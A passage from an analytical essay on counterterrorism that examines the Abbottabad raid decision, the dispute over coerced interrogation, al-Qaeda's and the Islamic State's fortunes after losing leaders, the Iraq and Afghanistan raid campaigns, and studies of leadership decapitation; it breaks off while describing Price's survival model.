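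Friedman and Zeckhauser think the numbers were more useful than Obama allowed. If estimates of 40 and 80 percent seem equally believable, it is sensible to act on their average, 60. Similarly, if one urn has 40 percent red marbles and another has 80 percent, picking an urn at random and drawing a marble gives a 60 percent chance of red. More believable estimates should count for more. Friedman told the radio station WUSF (2014) that by settling on 50/50, Obama in effect gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. The arithmetic supports him, since averaging 80 and 35 percent gives 50 only if the camp at 35 gets two-thirds of the weight, and most of the advisers were in the camp at 80.

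The highest estimates may still have been too high, because the people who gave them had spent years tracking the courier. That may have biased them, just as long pursuits biased the SEALs in Anbar. The advisers were also judging the same evidence, so ten estimates of 80 percent were not ten independent confirmations.

*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, argues that by "50/50" Obama meant that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and would have to decide anyway, not that he was estimating a probability. This interpretation fits his complaint about the numbers better, and it would mean that he had not made an arithmetic error.

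He did not need an exact figure in any case. Let *p* be the chance that bin Laden is in the house, *b* the benefit of a raid that finds him, and *c* the harm done by a raid on the wrong house. A raid is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the benefit of finding him was twice the harm of a mistake, the raid was justified at any probability above one in three. Everyone in the meeting except the people at 30 percent should then have favored it, and the disagreement between 60 and 95 percent should not have affected the decision. If the harm equaled the benefit, the threshold was 50 percent, which was exactly the president's estimate. A mistake could have been very harmful, since the raid meant sending troops deep into Pakistan.

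The president could also wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts report how far their estimate might move if they had more time. If another month of watching would move a 60 percent estimate to 20 or 95, that is a good reason to wait. At Abbottabad, another month was unlikely to help much, because months of surveillance had produced no identification and nobody could get inside. Waiting also risked leaking a secret that officials had kept even from Britain, Canada and Australia.

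On April 29, Obama authorized a raid, the option that offered the best chance of confirming who was in the house. Bombing would have spared American troops the risk, but it might have destroyed any documents inside and left the United States unable to prove whom it had killed. On May 2, Pakistani time, about two dozen Navy SEALs flew in from Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan. They had rehearsed on replicas of the compound in Nevada and North Carolina. One helicopter crashed inside the walls, but no SEALs were hurt. They killed the courier, his brother and bin Laden, and left with a large collection of documents and computer files.

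In an account written after the raid, with the benefit of hindsight, the CIA calls bin Laden's presence "the only conclusion that made sense of it all". Before the raid, one of the agency's most senior officials thought there was a 40 percent chance that this conclusion was wrong.

### Did coercion produce the courier lead?

The CIA had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on some prisoners. After the raid, officials cited the courier lead as proof that the techniques worked. In December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee's Democratic majority published the summary of an investigation that rejected this claim. In a passage quoted by The Commercial Dispatch, the committee found that the first information on al-Kuwaiti and the most valuable information on him were both unrelated to the techniques.

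The committee relied heavily on dates. Intercepted telephone calls and emails connected al-Kuwaiti with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in 2002, before any CIA prisoner did. That year four prisoners of foreign governments described al-Kuwaiti's age, appearance and family. The United States also recorded his voice that year, and analysts used the recordings to recognize him eight years later. Ghul gave his most accurate information before the CIA used the techniques on him.

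The agency wrote its reply in June 2013 and released it alongside the committee's summary. In the section *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014), the agency maintains that its prisoners did help to identify the courier and that the committee exaggerated what the agency had understood beforehand. It credits Ghul and another prisoner, Ammar al-Baluchi. The committee's Republican minority took the agency's side. The Washington Times (2014) quotes a CIA document, cited by the minority, that says Ghul added specifics after he was coerced, including that al-Kuwaiti had disappeared from Karachi in 2002 and had delivered a letter from bin Laden to al-Libi in late 2003.

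The agency has a point about the early material. In 2002 al-Kuwaiti was one of many people who knew Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and an analyst could not tell from a file of such names which one to spend eight years on. The details about al-Kuwaiti became useful once somebody explained what he did.

But that supports questioning prisoners, which nobody disputed. To defend coercion, the CIA would have to show that Ghul would have withheld the later details without it, and he was already talking before it began. The agency conceded that nobody can know whether it could have obtained the same information another way. The two most senior prisoners lied about the courier. Former officials told the Associated Press that Mohammed did not discuss al-Kuwaiti during waterboarding and acknowledged knowing him only many months later, under ordinary questioning. The CIA did learn something from the lies, but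 only because other people had already told it enough to recognize them as false.

The committee and the agency also disagreed about how the United States caught Mohammed. The CIA credited information from its prisoners, while the committee credited an informant it calls Asset X. He had offered in 2001 to reach Mohammed through someone he knew, but the CIA would not meet his price. It recruited him the following year, but a new officer then sent cables about him to a headquarters address that nobody was reading. The officer was about to drop him when a visiting colleague happened to overhear the conversation and recognized the names. A $25 million reward helped keep Asset X interested, and a few months later he was in the same place as Mohammed and texted his handler. Pakistani forces arrested Mohammed within hours or days. The CIA still maintained that prisoners' reports had shown it how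 valuable Asset X's access was, but the committee answered that this had been apparent since 2001.

### The Abbottabad documents

The seized papers show that nine years of hiding had weakened bin Laden's control over his organization. He wrote on computers with no internet connection, and couriers carried the files away on memory drives, so replies could take months. As Shapiro's model implies, the precautions that protected him also meant that he could send few orders and had trouble checking what became of them.

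In 2012 the Combating Terrorism Center, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, published 17 of the letters. In one, from 2010, bin Laden asked for teams in Pakistan and Afghanistan to attack aircraft carrying Obama or General David Petraeus. No such attack followed. He complained repeatedly that al-Qaeda's affiliates, the regional groups that had sworn loyalty to him, were killing too many Muslims and damaging the cause. He thought it was too early for the affiliate in Yemen to set up a state, but within weeks of his death its fighters had seized the city of Zinjibar and were governing territory.

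The CIA, by contrast, says the collection shows a leader who sent strategic, operational and tactical instructions and was "far from a figurehead". The letters do contain many instructions, but Nelly Lahoud, who studied nearly 6,000 pages of the papers for *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), concluded that al-Qaeda's central organization was too damaged to carry them out. The CIA also had an interest in portraying bin Laden as important, because it had spent ten years hunting him.

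The letters to Somalia are better evidence for the CIA's view. In August 2010 bin Laden told the leader of al-Shabaab, the main Somali militant group, to keep its ties with al-Qaeda unofficial, because a public union would bring it more enemies. Al-Shabaab wanted the union but complied while bin Laden was alive. His successor announced it in February 2012. So bin Laden could still refuse a group formal union with al-Qaeda by sending a letter, but he had much less success with anything that required other people to plan, spend money and report back.

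### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to announce that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's Egyptian deputy, would succeed him. Like bin Laden, Zawahiri had difficulty enforcing orders. In 2013 he told al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq to leave the war in Syria to a sister group. The Iraqi branch's leader publicly refused, and al-Qaeda disowned the branch, which became the Islamic State. The sister group broke away from al-Qaeda in 2016, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, is now president of Syria. Bin Laden might have held the groups together better, since his followers had sworn loyalty to him personally, though the Iraqi branch had often ignored him too.

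On July 31, 2022, a US drone killed Zawahiri on the balcony of a house in Kabul. Al-Qaeda has never named a successor. UN monitors suggested in 2023 that announcing one would be embarrassing because it would confirm that Zawahiri had died as a guest of the Taliban, who had promised not to shelter terrorists. They also suggested that the likely successor, Sayf al-Adl, was an embarrassing choice because he was living in Iran, a Shia state that many of al-Qaeda's Sunni followers detest.

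Al-Adl seems to lead al-Qaeda anyway. The report attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) calls him the de facto leader and describes the leadership as cohesive but isolated, with continuing discontent among ordinary members. The affiliate in Yemen, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, had begun to assert itself as the leader of the whole network, partly because the central leadership was so hard to reach.

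Al-Qaeda's affiliates now have most of its strength. The most successful is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), which operates in Mali and neighboring countries. ODNI's *Jama’at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM)* (2026), a US intelligence profile, traces it to a merger of four groups in March 2017. Its leader swore loyalty to al-Qaeda's leader, but also to the heads of al-Qaeda's North African branch and the Taliban. UN monitors estimate that JNIM has 7,000 to 8,000 fighters, according to Lewis's *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda’s Mali offensive, UN says* (2026). In April 2026, JNIM attacked Mali's capital and several other towns alongside separatist rebels, and killed the defense minister.

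*25 Years After 9/11* (Garofalo, 2026) describes a jihadist movement that has lost its center and expanded at its edges. The Abbottabad raid does not explain all of this. Al-Qaeda had branches in Iraq, North Africa and Yemen before 2011, and JNIM grew out of a war in Mali that began in 2012 for mostly local reasons. The pressure that drove bin Laden indoors had also been shifting power to the affiliates for years before the raid. His death removed the only person who could claim their obedience as al-Qaeda's founder, but the letters suggest that this claim already carried less weight than he wanted.

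Analysts still disagree about how much al-Qaeda's central leadership matters. The UN monitoring team's latest report, dated August 10, 2026, covers the period to early June. It found that al-Qaeda's senior leadership remained marginalized and that its ability to organize attacks abroad was unclear, according to Chu Hai College's summary, *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. About two-thirds of al-Qaeda and Islamic State fighters are now in Africa, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), a podcast from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. In an earlier episode, FDD's *UN report* (2026), Bill Roggio and Edmund Fitton-Brown, who once ran the UN monitoring team, reject the word "marginalized".

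The monitors' best evidence that affiliates still care about al-Qaeda's center is a ransom payment. In 2025 JNIM received about $50 million for a hostage, around ten times the usual price for a foreigner. Most of it went to JNIM's own units and helped pay for the offensive in Mali, but JNIM passed a share to the North African branch, which sent some to Yemen and some to the core leadership. Before 2001, however, the center trained and directed the men who carried out the attacks, while now it takes money from a group that decides for itself which war to fight. The monitors do not explain how they traced the payments, and no outsider has established how much reached the core leadership.

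## What did the raid campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan achieve?

By the summer of 2010, US commanders believed they had nearly destroyed al-Qaeda in Iraq. Four years later, under a new name and a new leader, the group captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. In Afghanistan, US forces hunted Taliban commanders for most of two decades, and in August 2021 the Taliban took over the country. The raids prevented neither outcome, but they probably achieved a lot in Iraq in the meantime and may have done so in Afghanistan.

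### Iraq after Zarqawi

Zarqawi, the Jordanian founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, wanted a war between the country's Sunni minority and Shia majority. In February 2006 his group bombed the Golden Dome Mosque in Samarra, a Shia shrine, and Shia militias began driving Sunnis out of mixed districts of Baghdad. The airstrike that killed him on June 7 did not slow the war. According to Shultz, there were more than 1,400 significant attacks a week by September 2006, nearly twice as many as the previous summer. The number peaked at nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007.

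Abu Ayyub al-Masri, an Egyptian, took over Zarqawi's group within a week of Zarqawi's death. By then, much of the killing was being done by Shia militias, who had never taken orders from Zarqawi. The national total of attacks is therefore a poor measure of whether his death weakened the group, though it does suggest that a civil war can continue after the death of a man who did much to start it.

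The leaders of Task Force 714's raiding teams thought they were winning long before violence fell. At the end of 2006, they told McChrystal that al-Qaeda in Iraq was "cracking". They had noticed that the group could no longer hold territory as it once had, and prisoners told interrogators the same. McChrystal admitted that this was counterintuitive, since violence was still rising. The teams may have been right, because a group can weaken while its enemies and rivals carry out more attacks, but they were also judging their own work.

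The total then fell sharply, to fewer than 200 attacks a week by the end of 2009. US military deaths fell from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009.

### Raids, troops and turncoats

Several things changed in Iraq at about the same time. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the surge, a temporary reinforcement of about 30,000 troops. General David Petraeus, the new commander, moved soldiers out of large bases and into neighborhoods to protect residents. Meanwhile, in what became known as the Anbar Awakening, Sunni tribes and insurgents who had fought alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq were turning against it. The United States paid many of them $300 a month to guard their own areas as "Sons of Iraq", who numbered about 100,000 by the end of 2007.

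The raids fit the timing less well. Task Force 714 reached 300 raids a month in August 2006, and attacks kept increasing for most of the following year. If the pace of raiding stayed the same while violence rose and then plunged, something else probably helped to reduce it. The raids may still have contributed, because losses accumulate. A network that loses ten more managers a month than it can replace may function for half a year before outsiders notice the damage.

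*Testing the Surge*, by Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, is the most careful study of the turnaround. They used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviewed 70 officers who had served in Iraq. They compared the trend in violence over the three months before the Sons of Iraq first appeared with the trend over the three months after, in the 38 areas where they could establish that date. They measured violence as a percentage of each area's worst month.

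Violence was falling by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq appeared and by 5.8 points a month afterward. At the slower rate, an area would need 20 months for violence to fall to half its peak, longer than the roughly 17 months in which the surge brigades came and went. At the faster rate, it would need fewer than nine. In 24 of the 38 areas, violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. The evidence clearly favored the troops alone as the explanation for the decline in only three areas.

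The study also found that the Awakening could not have spread without the troops. Sunni tribes had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq at least four times before:

- In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered men for local defense. The US military assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to help them, and the alliance collapsed when al-Qaeda in Iraq counterattacked.
- In 2005 al-Qaeda in Iraq drove a tribal force called the Hamza Brigade out of the town of al-Qaim.
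- Later that year a militia called the Desert Protectors largely broke up after the coalition insisted that its members be willing to serve away from home.
- The Anbar People's Council, formed in late 2005, had a wide following. In January 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed a police recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and by the end of that month it had killed almost half of the council's founding elders. The council disbanded.

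Al-Qaeda in Iraq also used decapitation, and it worked against the council. In 2007 the group killed Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, who had started the successful Awakening the previous autumn, but his movement kept growing. By then it had many other local leaders, and American troops were nearby to defend it.

In 14 of the 38 areas, the Sons of Iraq appeared between April and July 2007, while the surge troops were still arriving or had only just arrived. A steep fall in violence over the next three months could therefore owe as much to those troops as to the new allies. Biddle and colleagues answer that the result holds whether they compare one month or twelve before and after the Sons of Iraq appeared. This makes a fluke less likely, but it can't fully separate the effect of the Sons of Iraq from that of the troops.

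Other critics dispute the history. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) objects that the study treats the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. The study uses that picture to reject a rival explanation, that the killing stopped once Sunnis and Shia no longer lived side by side. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, find that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If they are right, causes already at work in 2006, including the raids and the first tribal defections in Anbar, deserve more credit.

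Biddle and his co-authors did not test the effect of the raids, noting only in a footnote that some observers credit the targeting of leaders. Their evidence still suggests how the raids and the Awakening could have helped each other. Former insurgents knew who belonged to al-Qaeda in Iraq, where its safe houses and bomb workshops were, and which roads it had mined, so they could give raiding forces excellent leads. Each raid that removed an assassin would in turn have made it a little safer for another tribe to change sides.

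Measuring how much the raids contributed to the fall in violence in Iraq would require comparing areas with many raids to areas with few, but the task force's records are secret. Shultz, whose account relies on people who took part in the raids, lists them as one of four causes, along with the new strategy, the extra troops and the Awakening. The commanders he interviewed agreed that raids could never have been enough on their own.

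### From near collapse to Mosul

In early 2010, Iraqi and US forces got inside the group's headquarters in Mosul. They captured people who handled its money, planning and recruitment, including lawyers who helped recruit released prisoners. On April 18 they killed al-Masri and Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, who led the Islamic State of Iraq, the name under which the group claimed to govern. Vice President Joe Biden, quoted by the White House (2010), called the deaths "potentially devastating blows" and said that Iraqis had led the operation.

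In June 2010 General Ray Odierno, the commander in Iraq, announced that US and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about 90 days. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he also said high-profile attacks and casualties in the first five months of the year were the lowest on record.

Counts like this depend on who qualifies as a leader. Shultz counts 26 insurgent leaders killed or captured in 2010. The Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda in Iraq is ‘broken,’ cut off from leaders in Pakistan* includes the head of Ansar al-Islam, a separate group, in its list of losses. But by any count, al-Qaeda in Iraq had lost most of its senior people in a few months.

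Odierno expected al-Qaida in Iraq to try to regenerate, and HeraldNet's *Most al-Qaida leaders in Iraq caught or killed, Odierno says* (2010) reports that his next aim was to keep lower-ranking fighters from moving up. The group had already announced some replacements, but Odierno wasn't sure the names belonged to real people.

The group's council chose Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as its new leader, and Hajji Bakr, a former officer under Saddam Hussein, ran operations. The group had lost most of its leaders, but it still had enough people to replace them, and its circumstances were about to improve.

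The insurgency's first source of recruits was the Sons of Iraq. The Iraqi government had promised them jobs, but fewer than 10,000 of more than 90,000 got one. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia, distrusted armed Sunnis and began to dismiss them. By October 2010, Iraqi officials believed that hundreds had joined the insurgency. Others secretly helped the insurgents while staying on the government payroll. The Americans had valued these men for their knowledge of how the insurgents worked, and the men now knew just as much about the Americans and the Iraqi police.

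The raids were also ending. Task Force 714 had cut back to two or three raids a night in 2009, partly because it had fewer targets and partly because it was handing missions to Iraqi special forces. Maliki increasingly used those forces against his political rivals. He also replaced capable Sunni officers throughout the army and police with loyalists. When the last US troops left in December 2011, the task force's base at Balad closed and its intelligence staff went home.

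Such gains can disappear quickly once the raids stop. The invented network from the discussion of Task Force 714 had 80 of its 200 managers left after a year of 300 raids a month. If the raids stopped and it could still promote or recruit 20 managers a month, it would be back to 200 in six months. The new managers would be less experienced, but they would have time to learn because nobody would be hunting them.

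Al-Qaeda in Iraq took a little longer than that. In August 2011 a suicide bomber killed 32 people in a Baghdad mosque. The civil war in neighboring Syria then gave the group recruits, weapons and territory, and it expanded there in 2013. In June 2014 it attacked Mosul and defeated 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and 30,000 federal police in six days. Al-Baghdadi declared himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims, and the group began to call itself the Islamic State.

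Americans still argue about who was to blame for the insurgency's recovery. Critics of President Obama say that he inherited a beaten enemy and let it recover by withdrawing US troops. US generals had wanted to keep 20,000 to 24,000 troops in Iraq, but by August 2011 the administration was proposing 1,600. Obama's defenders answer that Maliki would not ask for a larger force or seek the legal immunity that Washington required for its troops, and that no number of Americans could have made him share power with Sunnis. Shultz thinks both sides are partly right, because Maliki's refusal to share power made Sunnis willing to rejoin the insurgency and the US withdrawal left few people to catch them when they did.

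### The Islamic State's lost leaders

The Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria in March 2019, and al-Baghdadi died in a US raid that October. His successor, Abu Ibrahim al-Hashimi al-Qurashi, led the group for a little over two years, until he died in a US raid on his house in northwestern Syria in February 2022. The third leader died in fighting in southern Syria in October 2022. The fourth was dead by August 2023, when the group named a fifth, Abu Hafs al-Hashimi al-Qurashi.

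Two of those leaders lasted less than a year, and the group has published very little about any of al-Baghdadi's successors. This secrecy helps leaders avoid being found, but it also makes it harder for members to follow them. The Islamic State still kept its name and affiliates through four successions. It had already lost its territory to ground forces before most of them, so the deaths of its leaders cannot explain its decline from a government to a collection of underground cells.

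Those cells were still active in 2026. ABC News' *Senior Islamic State leader killed by US airstrike in northwest Syria* (2026) reports that they had been claiming attacks on Syria's new government, and that in February the group's spokesman called on followers abroad to attack Jewish and Western targets. An ambush in December 2025 killed two US soldiers and their interpreter. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in February that it had responded by killing or capturing at least 50 members of the group.

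On June 19, 2026, a US airstrike killed Ali Husayn al-Ulaywi, whom the command described as a senior leader. Syrian activists had reported that a strike on a motorcycle near a village close to the Turkish border killed one person. The command did not say what al-Ulaywi's job was, so outsiders have little basis to judge how much his death will matter.

The Islamic State made gains that year. Sampson (2026), in *Airstrike killed senior ISIS commander in Syria, CENTCOM says*, cites a US inspector general's report that about 150 of the group's prisoners escaped early in the year as front lines in Syria shifted. Up to 20,000 people left al-Hol, a camp for the families and associates of members, and nobody monitored where they went. The United States moved more than 5,000 other prisoners to Iraq, which may have prevented a much larger escape. It closed its last bases in Syria in April but was still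 able to find and kill a senior commander there in June.

### The target list in Afghanistan

McChrystal took command of the NATO force in Afghanistan in 2009, and Petraeus succeeded him in 2010. Raids on Taliban commanders, mostly at night, increased sharply under both men. The coalition's list of people to kill or capture, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, held 744 names in September 2010, according to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, which is based on leaked military documents.

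Most of these people were not senior leaders. The list had 44 names from Kunar, a province on the Pakistani border. Only one was in the highest of four priority groups, and more than 80 percent were in the third. Many belonged to local groups whose listed offense was attacking American or Afghan government forces. A former officer of SEAL Team 6, an elite US military unit, complained that by 2010 his colleagues were "going after street thugs".

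The most complete figures cover September 2011 to September 2012, when the special operations task force in Afghanistan carried out more than 2,000 missions, over 1,800 of them at night. It killed or captured 1,239 targets and 709 of their associates. The number of targets removed was two-thirds larger than the whole target list had been in 2010. Either the list had grown a great deal or new names were replacing old ones, and neither suggests that the task force was running out of targets.

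Relatives often replaced the men who were killed. In 2007, British special forces killed Mullah Dadullah, the Taliban's most senior commander inside Afghanistan, and his brother took over. A cleric in Kunar told the journalist Wesley Morgan that sons and nephews took the places of dead fighters. Such replacements may be less skilled as commanders, but they have a personal reason to fight.

Soldiers fired their weapons in fewer than 9 percent of the missions that year, and the military counted 14 incidents in which civilians were killed or hurt. The Intercept's source, who had read reports of the operations, said the real number was much higher. Even when no shots were fired, armed foreigners entered a family's home in the dark, and President Hamid Karzai demanded that Americans stop taking part in the raids.

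US forces also made enemies by acting on false information. Early in the Afghan war, a business rival falsely told them that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, was a militant. They bombed his house and killed several members of his family, then turned one of his lumberyards into an outpost. Matin became a formidable insurgent leader. Matt Trevithick, a researcher who traveled through the province in 2014, found that local strongmen had repeatedly drawn US forces into their own disputes.

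### What followed four killings

Targeted killings could also make the Taliban less competent. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, examined the weeks before and after the deaths of four Taliban leaders in 2007 and 2008. Dadullah was the most important of them. In March 2007 the Afghan government had released his brother Mansoor and four other prisoners in exchange for an Italian journalist. A US unit followed Mansoor to Quetta, Pakistan, where he met Dadullah. The unit tracked both men back into Afghanistan, and British commandos killed Dadullah on May 12.

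Wilner used news reports, official statements and the daily logs of private security firms to record every attack in the two or three weeks on either side of each death. Adding the four cases together gives these totals:

| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms and rockets | 180 | 207 |
| Roadside and other improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| All three | 332 | 352 |

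Attacks rose by 6 percent overall, but the Taliban carried out fewer suicide bombings, which take the most planning, and more shootings, which take the least. The share of their other bombs that failed rose from about 20 to 35 percent. Successful bombings, including suicide attacks, fell from 113 to 92.

Some of this could be chance. If suicide bombings happened at random and at an unchanged rate, a gap as large as 43 to 29 would appear about one time in eight. The rise in failed bombs is stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in fifty. But something other than the killings, such as better detection of bombs by NATO troops, might have caused that rise.

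The timing of the killings is a bigger problem. Three of the four took place between May and July, when fighting in Afghanistan usually intensifies, so attacks might have increased anyway. The second leader died only four weeks after Dadullah. If Wilner counted three weeks after Dadullah's death and at least two before the next killing, at least one week appears in his data as both "after" and "before".

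The Taliban's reaction is more revealing. Wilner cites a journalist's report that Taliban leaders left southern Afghanistan after Dadullah's death and sat idle in Quetta for several weeks. A month after the killing, Mullah Omar, the Taliban's supreme leader, barred members of the central command from working in the south and told local commanders to make their own plans. He also ordered that nobody build a following like Dadullah's, because a hero's death discouraged his men, and that four spokesmen all use the same name. Fighters also began to suspect one another of spying, and tortured and beheaded people they accused.

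Wilner takes these reactions as a sign that killing leaders can deter and demoralize the rest. They also show the Taliban preparing to lose more commanders. Omar gave up some control by letting local commanders plan for themselves, as Shapiro's model predicts, but fewer plans would be lost when the next commander died. Omar later dismissed Mansoor for disobedience, so family succession had not given him a reliable replacement. Wilner's study covers only a few weeks around each death, so it cannot show whether the Taliban were weaker a year later.

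### Operation Haymaker

As US troops left the valleys of Kunar and neighboring Nuristan between 2011 and 2013, the military's Joint Special Operations Command continued the hunt there from the air in a campaign it called Operation Haymaker. The main targets were al-Qaeda members hiding in the mountains, above all Farouq al-Qahtani. Commanders preferred drones because several helicopters had crashed in those mountains over the years.

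According to leaked documents published by The Intercept, Haymaker airstrikes killed 219 people from January 2012 to February 2013. At least 35 of them, or about one in six, were intended targets, whose killing the military calls a "jackpot".

The documents also compare airstrikes with ground raids over five months in 2012:

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets killed or captured | 13 | 19 |
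| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People captured | 61 | 0 |
| Success rate as the military counted it | 48% | 70% |

The military divided the number of intended targets by the number of operations, which makes airstrikes look better because it leaves out the other people killed. It also leaves out the 48 prisoners who were not intended targets, any of whom might have supplied the next lead. During those five months, about one in eight of the people killed was an intended target. Subtracting these figures from the campaign totals gives one in four for the other nine months, so the share was lowest when strikes were most frequent.

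People killed who were not the intended target were not necessarily civilians, because a Taliban commander may well travel with other fighters, but nobody reliably checked. According to The Intercept's source, the military recorded men killed in a strike as enemies unless there was evidence that they weren't. The figures show how rarely the dead were the intended target, but not how many were innocent.

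Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle* explains why strikes had become so hard to check. Before 2011, soldiers based in the valleys could walk to the site of a strike and talk to the families, sometimes within hours. After the outposts closed, the military mostly had pictures from the air, in which a shepherd with a rifle looks the same as a guerrilla with one. Officers told Morgan that they tried to avoid killing others by waiting for a target to walk off alone. But after a strike in September 2013 blinded a small girl, the Afghan government's investigator concluded that more civilians had died than the three the US military acknowledged.

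Sometimes it was unclear whether the target himself had died. In late 2012 a drone fired at a man whom analysts believed to be Qari Munib, a local Taliban commander. The military's record of the strike listed his identity as still to be confirmed. Five days later, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. Either NATO used the announcement to disguise the drone strike, or the drone had killed someone else.

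The military's own assessment of Haymaker rated the disruption of al-Qaeda's refuge as "marginal" and found that airstrikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, a loss the group could easily replace. Al-Qaeda's senior leaders were discussing using the area as a sanctuary after 2014. One Taliban prisoner said that nothing frightened the group's members more than drones, so the strikes probably made life harder for them, though they did not make them leave.

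### Allies, borders and time

In Iraq, the Americans had help from men who had recently been insurgents. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had murdered tribal leaders and taken over their smuggling income, until men who had hated the Americans preferred them to al-Qaeda. Biddle and his co-authors warned in 2012 that the coalition had no similar help in Afghanistan. It armed villagers there as local police, but they had not been members of the Taliban, so they could not identify its commanders or show soldiers where it kept its bombs. Recruiting them also took no fighters away from the Taliban.

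The two groups also had different places to hide. Wilner quotes a 2004 letter in which Zarqawi complained to bin Laden that Iraq had no mountains or forests to shelter in. The official who brought in his group's foreign fighters worked from Syria, but most of its leaders had to live within reach of the raids. The Taliban's leaders could go to Quetta, in Pakistan. American drones often struck militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, but hardly ever in the province around Quetta. US forces could therefore keep removing commanders inside Afghanistan while the men who appointed their replacements stayed safe across the border.

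The raids in Iraq stopped just as the government was driving Sunnis back toward the insurgency, but the war in Afghanistan suggests that continued raids alone might not have kept the group down. US forces kept killing and capturing Taliban commanders for years after leaving Iraq, relying increasingly on airstrikes, and the Taliban kept replacing them. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, before the last American troops had left. By then the Afghan army had largely stopped fighting, as the Iraqi divisions at Mosul had.

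## Does losing its leader end a militant group?

Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Taliban both lost many leaders but later captured cities. But after Peruvian police captured the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, the group's bid for power failed. The PKK, a Kurdish separatist group, declined steeply after Turkey captured its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999. Because individual cases can support either side of the debate, three researchers collected large numbers of them. Jenna Jordan concluded in 2009 that removing leaders is not an effective strategy. Bryan Price and Patrick Johnston each concluded in 2012 that it often helps.

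Early research on whether losing its leader ends a militant group was limited. Price reviews one study that compared 19 movements since 1750, including the Shining Path and the Mormon Church. Another study covered 60 leader removals, but most of its results could have been due to chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted:

| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
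| Cases | 298 removals, 1945–2004 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, 1975–2003 |
| Leaders included | Top leaders and the rank below | Top leaders only | Top leaders only |
| Outcome | Group collapses within two years | Group ends, however long that takes | War ends, or the government wins, in the same year |
| Comparison | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups that have lasted as long without losing a leader | Years in which attempts failed |

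### Jordan's two-year test

Jordan studied 298 removals of leaders, by arrest or killing, from 96 organizations, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2010). The groups ranged from Hamas to West Germany's Baader-Meinhof Gang. She counted a removal as a success only if the group was inactive for the next two years. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports that 17 percent of the removals, or about 51, met that standard.

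Jordan also found that these groups were less likely to collapse than groups that had never lost a leader. She concluded that even those that did collapse would probably have done so sooner if the state had left their leaders alone.

The 17 percent success rate is low partly because Jordan counted removals rather than groups. The average group in her data lost about three leaders. Suppose a group loses its leader in 1980, 1985 and 1990 and collapses in 1991. It contributes two failures and one success, although it ended soon after losing a leader. If all 96 groups had eventually collapsed that way, the success rate would still have been only about 32 percent.

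It is also unclear how strict the two-year rule was. Price describes the test as whether the group survived for more than two years, while the magazine says the group had to be inactive for two years following the attack on its leader. If a group fought on for six months and then dissolved, the attack would count as a success under Price's description but as a failure under a literal reading of the magazine's.

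The comparison with groups that never lost a leader has a more serious flaw. A group that falls apart in its second year has had little time to lose a leader, while one that survives for 20 years has probably lost at least one. A simple comparison can therefore make it look as if decapitation helps groups survive longer.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that losing a leader has no effect, and that every year each group has a 10 percent chance of ending and a 10 percent chance of losing its leader. After 20 years, more than 95 percent of the groups that never lost a leader will have ended, compared with fewer than 80 percent of those that did. A researcher could wrongly conclude from these figures that removing leaders helps groups survive.

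Jordan also compared groups of similar ages, which should reduce the bias. Some bias would remain if the age bands were wide, because the groups that lasted longest within each band would still have had the most chances to lose a leader. Her finding that decapitation prolongs the life of groups is therefore weak. The 17 percent figure does not depend on that comparison, and it suggests that killing a leader probably won't end a group within two years.

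### Price's survival model

Price handled the problem of time with a method that medical researchers use to compare treatments, with militant groups in place of patients and the loss of a leader in place of the treatment.

Price started from a database of 856 groups, including Germany's Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the Interior Ministry. He kept groups that had carried out at least four attacks and killed at least one person, and added a few from the terrorism lists of major powers. He dated each group's start from its first attack. If two years passed without an attack, he counted the group as having ended in the year of its last one.

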